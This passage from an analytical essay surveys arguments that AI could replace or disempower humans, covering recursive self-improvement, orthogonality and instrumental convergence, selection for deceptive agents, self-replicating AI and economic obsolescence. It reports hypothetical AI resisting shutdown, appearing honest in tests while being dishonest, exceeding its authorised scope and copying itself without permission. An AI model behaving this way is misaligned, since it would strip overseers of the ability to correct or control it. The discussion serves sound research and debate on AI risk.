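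Anthropic also blacked out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Salvaggio notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars, so it had an obvious interest in a report that made its technology look powerful. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, gave a different reason, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic may well have had both motives. The estimate deserves some weight because METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but it is one team's reading of evidence that almost nobody else can see.

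Employees' opinions deserve much less weight. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them, on average, about twelve times as productive. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that a survey of the company's staff was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at answering questions of this kind. In a trial that METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when they had taken 19 percent longer.

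Even if the figure of twelve were right, it would not contradict the smaller one. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.85 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. This could be Thorstad's bottleneck in a real company. But METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the slow half may be shrinking. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

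According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. That falls far short of the machine Good described, which would surpass every designer and continue the work without them.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster research is not by itself an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

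Their basic model has two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Capability, C, is how good the models are. Better algorithms make better models, and better models help to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

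ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

where Ȧ is the rate at which people and machines find improvements. The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, including the fishing-out that Thorstad described. The product is the loop that runs through the AI models. The total has to exceed 1 because a stock of ideas that is 1 percent larger needs 1 percent more new ideas a year just to keep growing at the same rate.

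Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.5, that 1 percent better algorithms make models 0.5 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up the search by 0.8 percent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so growth fades. If the 0.8 were 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and growth would feed on itself. The difference is small enough that a company could move from one case to the other without noticing at the time.

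Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch's index and estimated that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each extra point made that research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggested a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to research 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the threshold. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

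This was, as they said, a rough calculation from September 2026. METR's November assessment is a reason to suspect that the true figure is now higher than 9 percent, but it does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, but Anthropic's computing power was still increasing every month. The condition concerns what would happen if such inputs stopped growing, and no leading company has tried that.

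A much smaller experiment shows how a machine can improve itself without starting a loop. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint from November in which a freely available model changed some of its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But every session began again from the original weights, so no improvement contributed to the next one. In the terms of the table above, this is a single generation with a respectable gain. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody has yet replicated the work.

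Cunningham and colleagues also considered the possibility that the loop would take off only narrowly. AI systems might become superb at the tasks that improve AI, most of which involve code and measurable results, but improve much less at the other work people do. Chalmers had raised the same possibility when he asked which abilities would rise along with a self-improving one. In that case, the first ultraintelligent machine might be an extraordinary engineer but mediocre at law, nursing and politics. It could presumably help design specialist systems for those fields, but they would have to learn from patients and voters, who cannot respond any faster than they do now.

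People could also interrupt the loop, as Chalmers had expected they would want to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia disagreed. Vinge had argued in 1993 that such efforts were hopeless, because advances in automation give such a great advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Chalmers heard much the same from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who thought that fear of a foreign rival would keep the American government from holding back. This argument, like Moravec's version of it, leaves open a joint halt, provided that each competitor can check that the others are keeping to it.

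## Conflicting goals and natural selection, 2012 to 2026

Even if nobody stops the loop and machines become far more intelligent than people, they would not necessarily replace us. People are far more intelligent than both gorillas and rats. Gorillas are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests, but rats have followed us to nearly every part of the world, although we have spent centuries trying to poison them. The animals' fate has depended on what people wanted, whether the animals were in the way and how hard they were to get rid of.

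People could also lose control because of machines less intelligent than they are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If faulty software stopped a country's food deliveries, its citizens would no longer control whether they ate, but the software would not be in charge of anything.

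An argument that machines will replace us because they are superior therefore needs another premise. Some writers have argued that machines will have goals that conflict with ours, and others that natural selection will favour machines that displace us.

### Why intelligence does not fix a goal

Asimov hoped that computers clever enough to replace us might also be kind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), then at Oxford, gave a reason not to count on this. His "orthogonality thesis" is that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. That skill can serve any end, so a brilliant machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

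Bostrom gave several reasons why a brilliant machine might not give up counting sand as pointless. David Hume had argued that beliefs move nobody to act without some desire as well. If Hume was wrong, the machine's desire to count sand might still be strong enough to override its other reasons. And if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, understanding them might take some ability other than skill at planning. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life to satisfy it.

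Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so it refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees kindness but does not show that unkindness is likely. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, on the forum LessWrong, defends a narrower version, the claim that if people can build machines of human-level intelligence, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals. Even if engineers could build a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand, this claim does not predict what they will build.

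Bostrom thought that one way to predict a machine's goals was to ask whether it had inherited them. A simulation of someone's brain might keep that person's motives. A language model copies people much more loosely, but it learns from writing full of human aims, so its goals are unlikely to be a random draw from all possible goals. This is some reason for hope, although human aims include cruelty and ambition.

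### What most goals have in common

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi illustrates most of the list. It would stop calculating digits if somebody switched it off, calculate fewer if somebody gave it a different goal, and calculate more if it had more computers. People might switch it off, and they use land and energy that it could use for computers. It might cooperate with them for as long as that produced the most digits, but Bostrom warned that it would turn on them as soon as it expected destroying humanity to produce more.

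He argued that even a modest goal could create an unlimited demand for resources. A machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might finish them and then keep using more resources to recheck the count, becoming slightly more certain each time. This would happen only if using extra resources had no downside for the machine and it always preferred a tiny gain in certainty to none. A machine that needed to be only 99 percent sure would stop counting fairly soon.

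The argument is strongest for a machine that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. Bostrom acknowledged that a machine competing with others of similar power might gain nothing by trying to take more. It might even change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. The argument is also weaker for a machine that doesn't plan far ahead. A program that answers one question and then stops has little reason to make sure it is still running next year.

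### From a possibility to a prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers adjust billions of numbers inside a modern AI system until it behaves well in training, but do not write its goals. Many different goals could produce that behaviour. They might lead to different behaviour only later, when the system has options it never had in training.

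Yudkowsky and Soares compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet food helped them get enough energy to do so. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a machine trained to be helpful might end up with goals only loosely connected with helping anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that a superintelligence would not need people as workers or trading partners, and that a world full of healthy people would not be the best way to achieve its goals, whatever they were. They thought humanity would die because the superintelligence would use the Earth for something else.

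The part about training is persuasive, because machines with many different motives could behave well in tests. But the comparison with evolution also supports a milder conclusion. People drink diet cola and use contraception, yet most of them still love their children and try to stay alive. Natural selection shaped their goals imperfectly, but those goals are still related to survival and family. If training leaves machines with even a slight concern for people, a superintelligence with a galaxy's resources could spare us one planet and give up very little. Yudkowsky and Soares thought even this unlikely, because something other than living people might satisfy a concern that was slightly wrong. That could happen, but it is not certain enough to justify the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

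### Whether machines need a wish to dominate

Other researchers think such fears confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He thought people associate the two because human beings, who are products of competitive natural selection, have both. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present-day AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019, writing that intelligence does not create a drive for domination any more than horns do. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from 2026, likewise objects that people speculating about AI often expect machines to behave like living organisms, although machines are engineered and their goals have no evolutionary history.

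Bostrom could accept all of this. If intelligence can go with nearly any goal, it does not bring a wish to rule. He argues that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay in Quillette by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before it has done so.

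This shows that a wish to dominate isn't necessary, but not that real machines would act on such reasons. In an online debate with Russell in 2019, LeCun said that people would have to be incredibly stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. That is good advice, but it assumes that the machine ends up with the safeguards people intend, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. In 2026 several developers reported that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, so safeguards can fail, though exceeding instructions is much less serious than taking control of the world.

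### Selection among developers' machines

The danger discussed so far comes from a single machine with the wrong goals, but natural selection could also produce dangerous machines, even if most engineers did their work well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, argued that competition among companies and among armies would favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

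Hendrycks began with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. The conditions do not require genes or even living things. Hendrycks applied them to web browsers. Browsers differ from one another, take features from older browsers, and gain or lose users, and some, such as Internet Explorer, die out.

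AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies adapt them for different jobs. They inherit traits because developers build new systems with the designs, data and code of earlier ones. Developers copy the systems that sell and drop the ones that don't. Butler had already seen that people do the selecting for machines, and Hendrycks tried to work out which traits competition would make people select.

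In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has all the options of the first, plus illegal ones, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable, and competitors copy it. Another example compares a system that its owners can easily remove with one so embedded in their business that they dare not switch it off. The owners are more likely to keep the second. Hendrycks called such traits selfish, meaning only that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. In this sense, a cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest is selfish too.

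He expected this to happen quickly. Evolution usually takes thousands of years to change an animal species noticeably, but developers can change a program and copy it within hours.

But the agent that is allowed to break the law does not always win. Having more options helps only if it uses them well, and a company whose agents get caught will pay fines and lose customers. Hendrycks offered some historical evidence that competition erodes safety. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its programmers could inspect, whereas AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, taught itself chess and was much harder to understand. Developers had given up some understanding in return for stronger play, which is a real loss but does not show that they were selecting for selfishness.

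Whether a trait spreads depends on how many copies its carriers leave. Hendrycks relied on the Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970. When copies are exact, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for an agent with the trait and 0 for an agent without it, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average number. The left-hand side is the change in the trait's share of the population from one generation to the next.

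Suppose 10 out of 100 agents are willing to cheat. If companies make two copies of each cheat and one of each honest agent, the next generation has 20 cheats and 90 honest agents, and the cheats' share rises from 10 to about 18 percent. If companies instead catch and scrap half of the cheats and make one copy of every other agent, the next generation has 5 cheats and 90 honest agents, and the cheats' share falls to about 5 percent. Lewontin's three conditions hold in both cases, so we can use them to predict that selection will occur, but not which traits it will favour.

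### A shrinking share of a growing world

Selection can also work between groups, such as companies that machines run and companies that people run. Suppose that the machine-run group starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and grows by 50 percent a year, while the other group grows by 5 percent. The time it takes to catch up is

ln(99) / ln(1.50 / 1.05) ≈ 12.9 years

If the machine-run group grew by only 10 percent a year, it would need about 99 years. This time depends heavily on the difference between the growth rates, so people could not work out whether they had a decade or a century to respond just from knowing that machines had a permanent advantage.

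The table follows the faster case, starting from 100 units of resources in all.

| Years | Machine-run group | Human-run group | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 13 | 195 | 187 | 49% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 428 | 0.2% |

After thirty years, the human-run group has almost none of the total but more than four times what it started with. A falling share is therefore not extinction, or even poverty. (Nor could anything on Earth grow by 50 percent a year for very long, since thirty years of it multiplies the starting amount by about 190,000.)

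The outcome is much worse if the total cannot grow. Suppose the 100 units are land and the machine-run group has the same relative advantage each year. The shares change as before, but the human-run group holds 49 units after thirteen years and about a fifth of one unit after thirty. People need land, water and sunlight, and machines that bore them no ill will could outbid them for these. A small share is also dangerous where the side with the larger share wins, as in most wars.

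### Breeding or wild evolution

Boudry, of Ghent University, and Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, accepted in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but replied that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies, so selection has made many breeds meek and obedient. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but Boudry and Friederich argued that it greatly affects what kind of creature results.

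Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI systems are domesticated by this test. A company decided what to develop and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other programs in the wild. They expected developers to weed out systems that showed signs of selfishness, much as breeders weed out dogs that bite.

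Hendrycks's argument relied on competition, which might force developers to select for performance at the expense of everything else. Boudry and Friederich replied that airlines also compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because governments regulate airlines and passengers avoid dangerous ones. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

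Aviation is an encouraging example, but a plane crash is obvious, whereas a company may not find out for years that its AI system has been misleading it. Boudry and Friederich conceded that AI has far more uses than aircraft, which gives it far more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand it much less well. They also pointed out that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. In a forum post about the paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry wrote that Friederich was much more worried about AI than he was.

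Boudry and Friederich's argument is weakest for a machine that understands how people are selecting it. Such a machine might behave well in tests to survive them. They replied that it would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. That is correct, but training might produce some selfishness by accident, and selection could then preserve it. Developers, like breeders, can select only among behaviours they see. If they scrap every system that looks dishonest, they will still keep any dishonest system that appears honest.

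### Machines that might breed on their own

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that people might not remain the breeders of AI. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

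They also argued that comparing AI with farm animals is too reassuring. People breed cows for milk, which doesn't affect their control over the cows, but they select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that lets people control cows. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. Chess programs do show that a system can become more capable without rebelling, but they only choose moves, however good they get. Companies want AI agents that can use computers, spend money and deal with people, and those abilities would also help an agent that was trying to avoid control.

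Müller and colleagues also objected that AI has no single breeder. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy and alter it, and some will select for addictiveness or skill at evading filters. Boudry answered that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that every system will evolve the same dangerous traits. This is a good reply as long as the breeders want different things. If most of them are trying to beat competitors, they may all favour systems that are quick, cheap and free of supervision, and together produce something none of them would have chosen.

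The clearest danger would be AI systems that copy themselves without anyone's permission. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems had broken into computers to do so. They acknowledged that this was not yet evolution. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to differ in ways they passed on, and some would have to spread more than others over many generations.

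If that happened, getting rid of them would be difficult. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect attempt to delete self-copying programs would likewise spare those best at hiding. Boudry agreed, but he expected a long contest, like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He noted that early humans were an exception because they helped drive several large animals to extinction. He thought wild AI systems would be in a weaker position than those hunters, because people would have well-behaved AI systems on their side.

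Machines also still depend on people to make them. A program can copy itself in seconds, but each copy needs a computer to run on, and people mine the metals, make the chips and maintain the power stations. As Butler pointed out, this dependence does not prevent natural selection. But it gives people some means of control, because the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories. It also gives machines with the goal of staying in operation a reason not to kill everybody, at least until robots can do all this work. It protects people's freedom much less, just as a dairy farmer's dependence on his cows does not stop him from deciding how they live.

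The two sides disagree more about how soon the danger will arrive than about what to do. Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should act against a threat of serious or irreversible damage without waiting for full scientific certainty. The principle gives a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the threat is near. Boudry thought that they exaggerated how close it was, but he agreed that self-replicating agents should probably be banned. In a letter about the same debate, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) pointed out that regulators would need a way to measure when a system had become capable enough of evolving to require such controls.

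### Whether evolution implies progress

Asimov wrote that being replaced by more intelligent computers might be what evolution is all about. Szathmáry, who helped develop the idea of major transitions in evolution, warned of a similar outcome in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. He said that evolvable AI might bring a new transition in which it would "replace or at least dominate humans".

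A major transition is a change such as the appearance of the first cells or of human societies with language. As *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains, simpler forms of life normally go on existing alongside the more complex ones. Bacteria did not disappear when animals evolved, and a human body now contains about as many bacteria as human cells. So even if AI were the next major transition, the earlier ones would give us no reason to expect human extinction.

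Past mergers between organisms give more reason to worry about control. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They are now vastly more numerous than they would otherwise have been, but they can no longer live on their own. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers whether people and AI might combine into a new kind of individual. In heise online's *Research*, a report on a later study of this possibility, the researcher Hochberg calls such a change "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", although the parts often lose autonomy, which would matter a great deal if the parts were people.

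Evolution has no purpose of the kind Asimov's remark requires. Natural selection happens because some variants leave more copies than others in the conditions of the moment. It cannot prepare for the future, and it favours intelligence only when intelligence helps animals reproduce. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. An adult sea squirt has little use for a brain, and selection has favoured animals that don't keep one. Boudry and Friederich note that many forecasts of machine successors, old and recent, relied on an outdated picture of evolution as a climb towards perfection.

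If natural selection did favour machines over people, that would not make the result good. A "fitter" variant is one that tends to leave more copies, whether or not it deserves to. Hendrycks pointed out that male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. About a quarter of lion cub deaths happen this way. The behaviour spread because it helped males leave more offspring, but nobody would treat it as a moral guide for people. Hendrycks used such cases to argue against technologists who welcome machine successors as the next step in evolution. He added that unchecked selection could also be bad for the machines, which might be trapped in endless conflict with one another.

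If AI development is more like breeding than wild evolution, Asimov's remark fails for the simpler reason that machines would replace us because particular people had chosen to build them, sell them and put them in charge. Those people could not attribute the result to evolution, as we can when a species dies out in the wild without anyone deciding that it should.

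## Human obsolescence without a revolt, 2013 to 2026

Machines could make most people obsolete without ever disobeying an order, and the people who put them in charge would not have to wish anyone harm. A firm that buys software instead of hiring a clerk only wants cheaper paperwork. If enough firms, households and governments made choices like this, most people's work and decisions could become unnecessary.

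### Jobs at risk

In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical program to predict these labels from nine US government ratings of how much each occupation requires things like manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The program then gave all 702 occupations in the study a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70 percent as high risk.

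The figure is therefore an extrapolation from 70 expert guesses to a whole labour market. It also rests on the assumption that a computer either can or can't do each occupation, although most jobs are a mixture of tasks. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers did at work, and put the American share at 9 percent.

Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many jobs employers would cut. Ten years later American unemployment was below 4 percent, and employers had added roughly 20 million jobs. The paper gave accountants a 94 percent probability of automation, but the United States had more accountants in 2023 than in 2013. The second of the two decades has not finished, so the 47 percent estimate could still turn out to be right. The ranking of occupations already looks poor, because it placed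 writers and software developers among the safest, at about 4 percent each, and language models have since become good at much of what both do.

### What happened to the horses

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, expected people to lose their role as the most important factor of production, much as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors arrived. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth their feed, so farmers sent many to slaughter and bred fewer.

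The number of horses grew several-fold during the railway age, because trains brought more goods to the stations and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Horses did well as long as there was work the new machines could not do. Economists often point out that two centuries of machinery have not caused lasting mass unemployment. That is good evidence about machines that do part of what people do, but weaker evidence about machines that could do all of it.

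Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, which is how most of them have coped with machinery so far, but this will stop helping if machines can learn the new jobs too. People also own property, vote and make laws, so they have some say in whether machines are adopted, which horses never had.

### Comparative advantage and the price of machine time

Many economists would reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, is that a party worse at every task can still gain by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or pack 10 parcels, while a person can write one report or pack one parcel. Each parcel the machine packs means ten fewer reports, while each parcel the person packs means only one fewer. Together they therefore produce more if the person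 packs and the machine writes, even though the machine packs ten times as fast.

This shows that someone would gain by hiring the person, but not that the wage would be enough to live on. An hour of the person's packing saves a tenth of an hour of machine time. If machine time costs $50 an hour, no employer will pay the packer more than $5 an hour, because the machine would do the same work for that. At $5 an hour for machine time, the limit is 50 cents.

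Wages are therefore protected only while computing power is scarce. When Ricardo compared England with Portugal, neither country could manufacture more workers, but a company can manufacture more machines and will keep doing so as long as they earn more than they cost. Each additional machine pushes down the hourly price of work.

Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so 50 cents might buy more than it does today. That would help with films, medical advice and anything else machines can produce in quantity, but much less with land, or with food if machines and people competed for the same fields.

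### Two models of wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh described all human work as tasks that differ in complexity. They assumed that computers automate the simpler tasks first, then gradually more complex ones. They used AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean machines that can perform every task people can.

In their model, automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while investment in machines raises wages by increasing output and making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages rise if investment keeps ahead of automation. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse when machines reach it, and they may start falling earlier if automation outruns investment. Human brains are finite, so a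 maximum seems likely, but the model gives no estimate of how far away it is.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that competitive markets put compute and people to their most productive uses. He divides work into two kinds. Continued economic growth requires more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, but is possible with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance.

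He concludes that compute will eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. If only people grew food while machines produced ever more of everything else, food would become so scarce by comparison that moving some compute into farming would be profitable. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because the economy needs more food than a fixed number of people can grow. People may keep doing supplementary work, but they earn less than the cost of replacing them, because somebody would automate the job if they earned more.

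In Restrepo's model, wages therefore settle at or below the value of the compute that people's work saves, which is the ceiling in the parcel example. They stay above zero because compute always has other uses. But the economy keeps growing while wages do not, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, at least a hundred times Moravec's figure, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. That was equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, so compute was still scarce. He also cites a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴, of which eight billion brains would be a negligible fraction.

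Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If a small part of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced what it used to produce, it would earn its old wages, so an efficient economy must pay people at least as much outside the zone. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs land or minerals, because workers in the zone would have to outbid producers who use AI. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and land, and that people own the land anyway. The second point is little comfort to most workers, because land, unlike labour, is something many people do not own.

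The two models are closer than they first appear. Restrepo compares his final wages with those of an economy that has no compute, not with the peak that wages may reach just before machines learn the last tasks. During the transition, wages in his model adjust smoothly if limited compute makes automation gradual, but the wage for a skill drops abruptly when machines learn its last task if compute is plentiful and the delay is in finding the right algorithms.

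Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." Both models leave out politics, including how this change would affect people's political power.

### How people could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

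In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of national output, and about 60 percent of that output pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If machines do the work, the money goes to whoever owns the machines. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision will be slower than competitors that don't. Students and employers will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, which will make people even less able to compete.

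Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live well but command a shrinking share of the economy, as in the faster case of the growth table above. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Someone might still choose what to eat and where to live while having no influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably get food or shelter, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because companies no longer find it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains people need.

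According to the argument about culture, beliefs and customs have depended on people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. This limited harmful ideas only weakly, and a great many people died under ideologies that lasted for decades. AI systems can already write stories, recommend them and act as friends or romantic partners. If they came to produce and pass on most of a culture, harmful ideas could keep spreading whatever happened to the people who held them.

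People might not feel deprived at first. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures have little influence in the countries where they live, even though some of their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever. This part of the argument is the most speculative, since nobody has a good way to measure how well a culture serves people.

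States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped to bring about public education and wider political rights, because a government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reasons to treat them well. "Rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue or similar income, have less need to respond to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble them. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines that reliably followed orders would remove that worry.

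We might expect each of these institutions to correct the others, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why the corrections could fail:

- A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.
- A state could regulate what AI systems tell people. That would give officials great power over what voters know and believe.
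- Citizens could demand more direct control of the state. Their decisions would then be only as good as a culture that AI systems had helped to shape.
- Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

All of this requires only that companies, governments and individuals keep choosing whatever gives them an immediate advantage, and no machine has to plan it. Butler thought people would lose the power to give up their machines in the same way.

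Kulveit and colleagues show convincingly that people would lose one source of influence if nobody needed them, but they do not show that the other sources would be too weak without it or how long the process would take. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is open to doubt, because a society in which consumers lost their income and public institutions decayed might also stop building data centres, at least while it still needed people to build them.

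### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025. They started from the "resource curse", the observation that countries rich in oil or minerals often have corrupt governments and poor citizens. A ruler whose income comes from oil gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine expected AGI to have the same effect everywhere, because governments and companies that could earn their income from machines would lose their reason to invest in people.

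Drago and Laine concentrated on the motives of powerful people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also considered that nobody might remain in charge. The intelligence curse could therefore leave a small group of owners and officials in control. Drago and Laine also predicted that companies would automate junior jobs first, by no longer hiring for them, and later replace more senior staff.

The comparison with oil does not prove that decline is inevitable. Norway found a great deal of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with excellent public services. It already had strong institutions and an educated population when the money arrived, as many rich countries do now. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. But even Norway's government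 needed Norwegians to teach children and staff the police, so no oil state has shown what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

### What could still protect people

The most obvious protection is to own shares in AI companies, directly or through a pension fund, because shareholders would grow richer as the machines produced more wealth. But many people own no shares, and those who do may still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to factory owners. Many of those families stayed rich, so the example is better evidence that owners would lose influence than that they would become poor.

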